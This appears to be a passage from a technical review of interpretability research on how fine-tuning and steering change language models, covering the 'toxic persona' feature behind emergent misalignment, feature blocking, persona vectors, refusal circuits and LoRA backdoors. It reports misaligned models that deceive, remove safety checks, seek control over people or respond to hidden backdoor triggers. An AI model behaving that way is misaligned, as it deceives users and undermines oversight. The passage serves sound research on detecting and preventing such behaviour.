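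Both tests need random features as controls. When adding a feature, the control vectors should have the same length as the real one. When removing features, the controls should be active about as often and as strongly as the real ones, because removing an inactive feature does nothing.

### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues started with the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most in their misaligned models. They added each one to the original GPT-4o at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effect.

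None of the nine features that increased most was among the ten that best controlled misalignment. Of those ten, the "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect and ranked tenth by increase. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. It also responds strongly to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character without rules. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When it was offered a single wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

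Models trained on correct advice served as controls and stayed aligned. The change in the toxic persona feature separated them perfectly from the misaligned models. Some separation was expected, because the feature came from a list of features that had become more active in many of the same misaligned models.

A better reason to believe the explanation is that it shows why training would raise the feature. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original model, changed nothing else, and measured how well the model predicted each training dataset. Its predictions improved on all the wrong-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the correct-advice ones. Fine-tuning optimises for this improvement, so raising the feature is an easy way to fit wrong advice about cars. This connects the training data to the behaviour, because a villain who gives bad car advice would also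 suggest robbing a bank.

The feature could also serve as an early warning, since it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, a GPT-4o model trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had risen. Other tests then showed that the model was more deceptive than a control and more willing to remove safety checks. However, the feature's activity stayed fairly low when fine-tuning on some human-written datasets made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and produced some misaligned answers.

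No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as the fine-tuned models. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

### Features that fell

Wang and colleagues looked for features whose activation had risen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Several of these features concern giving advice or answering questions. The one whose activation fell most is also the most active feature on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%.

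Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Finding that a feature fixes a problem does not show that a change in that feature caused it.

### The same test on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeated the search on four open models, using fine-tunes on bad medical, legal and security advice. For each model, the researchers read the labels of the most changed features and selected about 30 that seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks or manipulation. About 20% of these caused misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. The size of a feature's change did not correlate with its effect.

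For three of the models, the study also tested 50 random features from the same lists of most changed features. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers at each feature's best strength, again with incoherence held to 10%:

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

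The random features had also changed a lot, so this is good evidence that most changed features do not cause the behaviour on their own. Labels help find the exceptions, although four out of five plausible labels were wrong.

Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning reached at most 35%. Because steering pushed the model further than fine-tuning did, this result doesn't establish how much the feature contributes to the fine-tuned model's behaviour. A feature with a large effect at that strength may have a small one at the level that fine-tuning produces.

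The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently realign the misaligned models across the three subjects. These features were sufficient to produce misalignment, but the fine-tunes probably worked largely through other mechanisms.

### Blocking the features during training

A stricter test of necessity is to stop training from changing the features in the first place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first searched for features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They chose 20, then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

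$$\mathcal L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i^1-z_i^0\big)^2+\sum_{i\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i^0-z_i^1\big)^2\Big].$$

The set $K^+$ contains the chosen features that became stronger in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains the chosen features that became weaker. The strengths of feature $i$ in the original model and the model being trained are $z_i^0$ and $z_i^1$. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

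Ordinary training on wrong financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers on a separate set of test prompts. A moderate penalty on the 20 features reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same features also reduced misalignment when the training data gave bad advice on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, one setting removed 93% of the misalignment, and the models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. Penalising random features, or simply the most changed ones, had at best a partial effect.

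Misalignment gradually came back with further training. To find out where it arose, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at layer 20, where they had applied the penalty, with those of the original model as each word was generated. The misalignment disappeared, so it had not simply moved to later layers. A new search at layer 20 found other features that could steer misalignment, and blocking both groups kept it lower. The 20 features were necessary for the way misalignment first develops in training, but when they stayed blocked, further training produced it through other features.

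### Removing the features behind a skill

In their maths study, where 100 features accounted for 25% of the change, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing features. They ranked features by how much fine-tuning had changed them, then set more and more of them to zero. Accuracy on a maths benchmark fell rapidly, while zeroing random features left most of the model's ability intact.

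The contrast shows that the changed features matter for mathematics, but the control is weak. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given maths problem, so removing a random one usually has no effect. Removing features that the original model already needed for arithmetic would also lower accuracy, even if they had nothing to do with what fine-tuning added. A more specific test would return the changed features to their original strengths and check whether accuracy falls back to the original model's level.

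Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a better control in a study of Gemma 2 2B. They selected features that are active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, then compared the effect of removing them with the effect of removing the same number of other features that activate about as often and as strongly. In one task, the model must learn from examples which words go with which label. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features did more damage than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE.

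### Predicting behaviour from the size of a shift

Steering thousands of features is expensive, so it would be useful to predict a model's behaviour from its activations alone. Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector $v$ is the direction in activation space for a trait such as sycophancy. The predictor is how far fine-tuning moves the average activation along it:

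$$s=\frac{(\bar h^1-\bar h^0)\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

Chen and colleagues found that models which had moved further towards a trait also tended to show more of it.

This is a correlation, and a consequence of the behaviour could predict it as well as a cause could. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the Big Five personality traits in which linear directions detected a trait well but were weaker at producing it. Chen and colleagues also test causation by steering the model during fine-tuning to prevent the shift. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this steering with their own penalty and found that the penalty reduced misalignment more for the same performance on the training task. However, developers of a method often get better results from it than from its rivals.

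Part of the shift may have nothing to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B towards 24 different traits, one per fine-tune, and compared the resulting shifts on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, mostly because every fine-tune moved the model in one common direction. The component in that direction was about 52% of the length of each shift. If a persona vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the common direction, that component of a shift of length 10 will add about 1.6 to $s$, whatever the model was trained on.

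Even after the common direction was removed, pairs of traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed no more in opposite directions than random pairs did. This does not refute persona vectors, because neutral prompts may not bring these traits out, but it means that $s$ needs control fine-tunes as much as a feature signature does.

### Collapse as a further explanation

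The toxic persona account assumes that a misaligned model has switched to a morally worse character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the model has also become worse at playing characters in general. They asked four models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tunes on secure code served as controls.

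GPT-4o chose answers at either end of the scale 19% of the time originally, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers also became less repeatable. Among 3,000 combinations of character and question, the highest and lowest answers differed by at least four points in 109 cases after insecure code, two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. General knowledge did not decline detectably in any of the four models. GPT-4o also answered perfectly on a simple task with the same response format, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the questionnaire results.

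Costa and Vicente then looked inside one model, Qwen3 235B, and measured how many directions its activations use to tell 1,000 characters apart. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th main direction, the effective number of directions is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure is 4 when four directions are equally important and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would not change it. At the final layer, it fell 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tunes was only half a percentage point.

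The questionnaire results are fairly convincing, since they recur in all four models. The internal evidence is much weaker because it comes from one training run per condition and the effect is mostly confined to the last layers. It is also purely observational, whereas interventions in both directions support a causal role for the toxic persona feature. The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, and adding the toxic persona feature might cause some of the collapse. Steering the original model with the feature and giving it the same questionnaire could test this.

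### Features without a stable effect

Steering experiments usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide large differences between them. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If $v_a$ is the direction of this change in context $a$, scaled to length 1, the agreement over $n$ contexts is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

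$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}v_a\cdot v_b.$$

A feature with one consistent effect has a $C$ close to 1. Among 239 selections of features from the copying and rule-following tasks, only three had effects that pointed in a single direction. Such effects were also rare among features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in. Of the fact-related features with enough data to judge, the number with a single direction was 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs.

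A feature that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret and important to the model without always pushing the model's output in the same direction.

The test is probably too strict for a behaviour like sarcasm, which a model can express in many different words. The toxic persona feature could affect the next token differently in every context and still make the answers malicious every time. But some features probably cause a behaviour on one kind of prompt and suppress it on another. If these effects averaged out to near zero, the features would seem not to affect the behaviour. Results for each prompt, or at least each type of prompt, would reveal them.

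### Features chosen because they steer well

A search that tests 1,000 features and keeps the best ten will favour features that scored well by chance. If no feature had any effect and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 1,000 would still appear to raise misalignment by about 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues chose their features using the same 44 prompts they used for the main results. Chance is unlikely to explain the score of the toxic persona feature, which also reduced misalignment in separate models, but it could have inflated the scores of weaker features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this problem by testing on new prompts.

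More prompts will not fix a second bias. Steering finds features that can produce a behaviour, and the fine-tuned model may have produced it in another way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address this with a score that depends on both a feature's potential influence and its actual activity. For a given answer, the score of feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is

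$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over a wide range of prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change would make the answer less likely. The first factor measures how much the feature could promote the answer, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature that could strongly promote the answer therefore scores zero if it is no more active than usual.

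In one study, researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice. Each pair had one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and they ranked features by how much their gradient-based attribution scores differed between the two. The top 100 contained more features that could steer misalignment than the 100 features whose activation differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model. The method also needs only the misaligned model. But it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature changes, so the top-ranked features still need to be tested by steering.

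The strongest feature in that study shows why specificity needs testing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, and it is most active on heated political argument. It ranked first both for misalignment and for a separate problem, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and the endorsement problem by 40%. The two problems may share a cause, or the feature may make any answer more extreme. Measuring how steering with it affects a dozen unrelated behaviours would help to distinguish these explanations.

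To find out how much of a fine-tune's effect passes through a feature, the dose should come from the fine-tune itself. A researcher can run the original and changed models side by side on the same text, measure how much the feature has risen at each token, and add exactly that amount to the original or subtract it from the changed model. If $B$ is the rate of misaligned answers, the two results as shares of the total effect are

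$$\frac{B(M_0+\text{rise})-B(M_0)}{B(M_1)-B(M_0)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{B(M_1)-B(M_1-\text{rise})}{B(M_1)-B(M_0)}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning increases a feature's activation and raises misalignment from 0% to 30%. If adding the same activation increase to the original model produces 6% misalignment, it reproduces 20% of the effect. If subtracting it from the fine-tuned model lowers misalignment to 12%, that removes 60% of the effect. The feature would then be involved in most of the effect, but could produce only a fifth of it without the other changes from fine-tuning.

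## How steering vectors act on a model

Researchers can test whether a feature causes a behaviour by adding the feature's direction to a model's activations. However, developers compute most steering vectors from contrasting prompts rather than taking them from a feature dictionary. They know every number in such a vector and can see that it changes the model's answers, but they don't know which features it acts through.

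### What contrasting prompts leave in a vector

The simplest recipe takes one pair of prompts, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common extension to many pairs, known as contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\big].$$

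Here $x_i^+$ is a prompt that shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ is the paired prompt that does not. For example, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, made a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The two prompts in each of their 340 pairs contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. They took the activations at that final letter and randomised which answer was A and which was B.

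Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps every consistent difference, including unintended ones. The randomised letters guard against one of these. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made vectors without that precaution, using questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They took the activations just before the answer, then changed the letters at test time while keeping the vectors fixed.

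With the original answer letters, steering moved the models towards the target answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. In one test with new letters (A for expected, B for taboo, C for normal), the models still moved towards the old letters by 3.00 and moved away from the intended meaning by 0.33. The vectors had mostly captured which letter the model was about to answer. When Gao and colleagues used activations from before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished.

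They also split each vector into two parts, one along the directions that most affect the model's choice between letters and one containing the rest. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and accounted for 96.3% of its effect on that choice, while the remaining 84.6% accounted for 1.0%. A description of such a vector based on its largest components could therefore easily focus on parts that have almost no effect on that choice.

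How much a steering vector follows an option's letter rather than its meaning depends on the model and the task. In a fuller test that also varied the order of the options, the vectors for Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, and the overall result on a dataset of everyday moral judgements also favoured the meaning. Finding out which one a vector follows requires changing the format and testing again.

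A vector can also mix several concepts related to the intended one. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B with the average difference between biomedical questions and general instructions. A second model then named the most prominent concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers. These concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, scientific studies and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. It would be fair to label the vector "medical", but hard to predict from that label what the vector adds to a given answer.

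### Why a sparse autoencoder misreads the vector

A steering vector has the same number of dimensions as an activation, so an SAE can take it as input and decompose it into features. In earlier attempts, the resulting lists included irrelevant features, and vectors rebuilt from those lists often no longer steered the model well. Mayne and colleagues found two reasons for this, using Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE.

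The first is that the vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's offsets dominate the result. Activations have a large part in common whatever the text, and training sets each feature's offset $b_i$ to cancel that part's contribution. Subtracting one activation from another has already removed the common part from a steering vector, so $b_i$ has nothing left to cancel and shows up as a feature strength. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by also encoding a vector of zeros:

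| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for a vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Only about 6 of the 95 units for feature 4888 come from the steering vector. The other 89 come from the offset, and lengthening the vector doesn't remove them. At ten times the length, the vector would contribute about 60 units, still less than the offset.

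The second reason is that an SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, whereas a steering vector can work by weakening features. Of the features that fired on either group of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative group. The SAE gives these features a strength of zero, as if they were irrelevant.

Worse, a negative component along one feature can appear as a positive component along another. Feature 14004 fired on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 rarely fired on either group, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 14004 (a cosine similarity of −0.82). The vector therefore points towards 3517, and the SAE shows 3517 as active. A researcher would report 3517, which had almost no role in the prompts, and miss 14004.

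### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations of both prompt groups first and subtracting the results:

$$\Delta z_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[z_i(x_j^+)-z_i(x_j^-)\big].$$

This is the same subtraction that gives the signature of a fine-tune, with two groups of prompts in place of two models. The SAE now encodes only real activations, so its offsets work as intended, and $\Delta z_i$ can be negative. Feature 14004 would get a clearly negative value and feature 3517 a value near zero. Averaging the reconstructions within each group and subtracting gives $v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z+\Delta e$, where $\Delta e$ is the part of the vector that the features don't reconstruct. Mayne and colleagues warn that encoding twice introduces two sets of SAE errors, and they did not test the method.

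Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, put the idea to use. They found that the raw list was dominated by features that fire on all sorts of text, so they dropped every feature active more than 1% of the time, along with those that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. They kept the largest remaining changes and used a linear model of how steering affects features to compute a vector that should produce them. A language model scored the steered text for behaviour and coherence, each from 0 to 1, and they multiplied the two scores. The table gives averages over nine goals, such as praise or talk of weddings:

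| How the vector was made | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in activations | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Direction of one hand-picked feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Computed to raise one hand-picked feature | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Computed to produce the encoded difference | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The last row is about twice as good as the first on the smaller model, but much of the gain comes from the linear model, which the third row also uses. The encoded difference adds about 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.05 on the larger one. This is some evidence that the feature list contains the right features, but it doesn't show that the list explains the original vector, because Soo and colleagues built a new and better vector.

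Other work also aims mainly to improve steering. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues amplify the SAE features that best separate the two prompt groups and report success rates 4–16% higher. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) compares how often features fire in each group instead of how strongly. On Llama 3.1 8B, this beat Morise's own version of Zhao and colleagues' method for six of seven types of question that the model was meant to ask. However, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports no clear advantage for SAE-based steering in comparable settings.

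To test the explanation directly, a researcher could steer with $W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z$ alone, then with $\Delta e$ alone, and compare the effects with that of the full vector. If most of the effect came from $\Delta e$, the feature list would not explain the vector, even if $\Delta e$ had a small norm.

Hiramatsu and colleagues train a very small SAE, with 16 features, on differences between activations instead of using the general dictionary. They match each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts, then subtract. Because the SAE is trained only on these differences, a steering vector is a normal input for it, and a concept that weakens can get its own direction. On the medical data, its features included cell signalling, treatments and research findings. The concepts that one feature added to different answers had an average similarity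 of 0.33–0.46, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.14–0.21 for the original vector.

Part of that improvement comes from selection, because language models first discarded features that were off-topic or didn't match their descriptions. Hiramatsu and colleagues checked this by applying the same filter to randomly chosen single differences, and the SAE still did better in most settings. However, the 16 features exist only for one dataset, so nobody can compare them with the signature of another vector or fine-tune.

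### The path through later layers

A perfect list of the features in $v$ would describe what goes into the model, but not the effects it has there. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces these effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B for vectors that control refusal, a behaviour that safety training instils.

Their method adapts activation patching. In its usual form, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first. Most such studies look at a single output token, but a refusal is a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the steered and unsteered models the same prompt and the same finished answer, and compared their predictions at every position. They skipped positions where both models preferred the same next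 token. Elsewhere, they measured

$$m=\mathrm{logit}(y)-\mathrm{logit}(y^*),$$

where $y$ is the steered model's preferred token, $y^*$ is the unsteered model's, and a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

A connection runs from the output of one component, such as an MLP, to the input of a later one. Patching each connection separately would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated its importance as

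$$(u-u^*)\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\nabla m\Big(\frac{k}{10}\Big).$$

The first factor is how much steering changes the signal $u$ that the connection carries. The second is how strongly $m$ responds to a change at the connection's receiving end, averaged over ten steering strengths from a tenth to the full amount. They built a circuit, a connected part of the network, from the most important connections. They tested it by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value.

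About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of steering's effect on $m$. The circuits had 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The remaining connections recovered almost none of the effect by themselves. These figures measure preferences between tokens in a fixed answer, so a model restricted to the circuit might not write the same answer on its own.

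For Gemma and Llama, they also compared three vectors, all applied at the same layer. One was the usual average difference. The other two were trained, one to make example answers more likely and the other to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet whenever they compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger circuit contained at least about 90% of the smaller one's connections. The largest circuits in this comparison had about 14% of all connections, so chance would give an overlap of about 14%.

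A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, without a vector for an unrelated concept as a control. Perhaps any vector added at that layer acts mostly through the same main pathways, in which case the overlap would be weak evidence about refusal in particular. They acknowledge that some of the findings may be specific to refusal.

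### Where attention looks and what it copies

An attention head does two things. It first decides how much weight to give each earlier position in the text, by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each of the others. Then it copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Leaving out a rescaling step, the head's output at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{OV}h_j,\qquad \sum_j A_{tj}=1,$$

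where $A_{tj}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it. A steering vector could act by changing where the head looks ($A$) or what it copies ($W_{OV}h$).

To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model before each new token, saved its attention weights, and made the steered model use them. They did the same for the copied values, and in two further tests removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLPs:

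| Change to the steered model | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention weights held at unsteered values | 8.83% |
| Copied values held at unsteered levels | 64.00% |
| Vector's direct contribution to values removed | 47.00% |
| Vector's direct contribution to MLPs removed | 45.17% |

Steering works mainly by changing what the heads copy. The loss from fixing the weights was larger in Llama, at up to 15%, but still far smaller than the loss from fixing the values. The losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

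Some of this follows from adding the same vector everywhere. If every $h_j$ becomes $h_j+\alpha v$, the copied part becomes

$$\sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{OV}(h_j+\alpha v)=\sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{OV}h_j+\alpha\,W_{OV}v.$$

The attention weights sum to 1, so the head adds $\alpha W_{OV}v$ regardless of which tokens it attends to. The same vector also shifts every key by roughly the same amount, and this shift largely cancels in the softmax. The cancellation isn't exact, because the query changes too and models encode the distance between positions. The shift from a vector added at just one token wouldn't cancel this way and might well increase attention to that token, so the 8.83% figure may not apply to that kind of steering.

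The term $W_{OV}v$ also shows how a vector's content can be hidden until a later layer transforms it. A common way to inspect a vector is to multiply it by the model's output matrix and see which tokens it would promote. For one of the trained refusal vectors in Gemma, the top tokens included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", which are unrelated to refusal. After multiplication by the $W_{OV}$ of individual heads, the same vector promoted words such as "never", "forbidding" and "safety". Cheng and colleagues picked these examples from the top 20 tokens for each head, so the full lists are less coherent. In one head, words related to harm appeared only after they reversed the sign, which suggests that some of the vector's effects oppose others.

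### Different vectors with the same effect

Vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects if later layers respond to only part of each. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in the output scores is approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to each direction in the activation. If $Jv_0=0$ for some direction $v_0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

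and no test of the model's output can distinguish $v$ from $v+v_0$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that good steering results cannot show that a vector represents a particular concept.

The logic is sound, but their experiments support a weaker claim. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards traits such as formality, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers rated the trait nearly the same with and without the addition, but the random vectors also changed the models' output scores, which the classifiers didn't measure. For formality in Llama, steering moved the output scores by a distance of 119, and the random addition moved them by a further 64. For Qwen, the distances were 44 and 41.

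In another of their comparisons, two sentiment vectors for Llama, made by different methods, pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but led to similar sentiment scores. This could mean that many directions produce the same sentiment, or that neither vector had much effect on it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing both scores with the unsteered model's score.

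They also estimate that about 94% of Llama's activation space has no effect on the output. They base this on how activations vary over just 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 200 directions. A direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. $J$ also differs between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence on what different vectors share. They zeroed the entries that contributed least to each refusal vector's effect, and in Gemma most of the effect remained after they had zeroed about 85% of the entries. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors significantly more than expected by chance. For attribution, it makes sense to weight each part of a vector by its effect on the model rather than by its size.

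### One vector, different effects on different prompts

As with single features, the average effect of a steering vector can hide large differences between prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average, but the size of the effect varied from question to question, and steering was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Earlier studies that Braun cites found that on some questions steering had almost no effect or moved the model away from the intended answer.

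A count of true reversals has to allow for chance, because a vector with no real effect would move the model slightly the wrong way on about half the questions. Steering with random vectors of the same length on the same questions would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

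$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where each trace is the total variance of the activations within one prompt group. If the group averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is $4/16$, or 0.25. It had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model's preferences responded to steering.

They also made artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. This suggests that a low ratio is a reason to doubt what a vector represents, as well as how well it will steer, because the vector may consist largely of things other than the concept. However, the evidence is correlational, and the tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions.

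How well steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's output matrix to activations at intermediate layers and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 simple concepts, the best score at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa distinguishes three cases. A concept may be absent from a layer, in which case no steering method can use it; present in a form that the output matrix cannot decode; or present in a form that it can. Vectors made by averaging differences worked only when the output matrix could decode the concept. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, a small trained network could recover most of the answers to factual and pattern-completion prompts, but steering there had no effect.

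For these simple concepts, steering therefore works best at layers where the vector already resembles the output token, so its success is less informative about how the model represents the concept. The letter effect that Gao and colleagues found was also strongest at later layers. At half the models' depth, the vectors followed the intended meaning slightly more than the letter, but at three quarters they clearly followed the letter. Steering can work differently for behaviours such as refusal. Billa found that a refusal vector worked well in the middle of a small Llama model.

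Even the sign of the average effect can depend on the test. Gao and colleagues steered two Llama 2 models with published vectors and compared multiple-choice scores with freely written answers. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but had no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made the written answers more sycophantic.

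This limits what a single attribution can show. Suppose a feature has an effect of +2 on 65% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Its average effect is 0.95, which describes neither group. The refusal circuits have a related limitation. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts on which steering had successfully changed the answer, so their circuits explain only how steering works when it succeeds. Tracing the failures separately could show whether the steering signal never reaches the circuit on those prompts, or reaches it but is outweighed by a stronger signal from the text.

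## Reading LoRA updates and edits of single facts

The effect of a weight update is harder to describe than that of a steering vector because it depends on the input. But the weights show what a fine-tune responds to as well as what it adds, and anyone with both versions of the model can look for these without knowing which prompts to try.

### One direction in, another out

A LoRA update $\Delta W=BA$ of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one pieces. If $b_k$ is the $k$-th column of $B$ and $a_k$ the $k$-th row of $A$, the update adds

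$$\Delta W\,h=\sum_{k=1}^{r}(a_k\cdot h)\,b_k$$

to the matrix's output. Each piece detects one direction, $a_k$, and writes another, $b_k$.

Suppose the input has only two numbers, one for cars and one for health, and the output has one for sarcasm and one for caution. Take the update

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

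The first piece detects cars and writes sarcasm, and the second detects health and reduces caution. For a car question with activation $(3,0)$, the update adds $(6,0)$ to the output, and for a health question with activation $(0,3)$, it adds $(0,-3)$. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the update adds nothing when the activation is at right angles to every detected direction. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour switched on by a secret trigger in the prompt, can therefore be invisible on every prompt without the trigger. In practice features overlap a little, so the update often still has a faint effect on those prompts.

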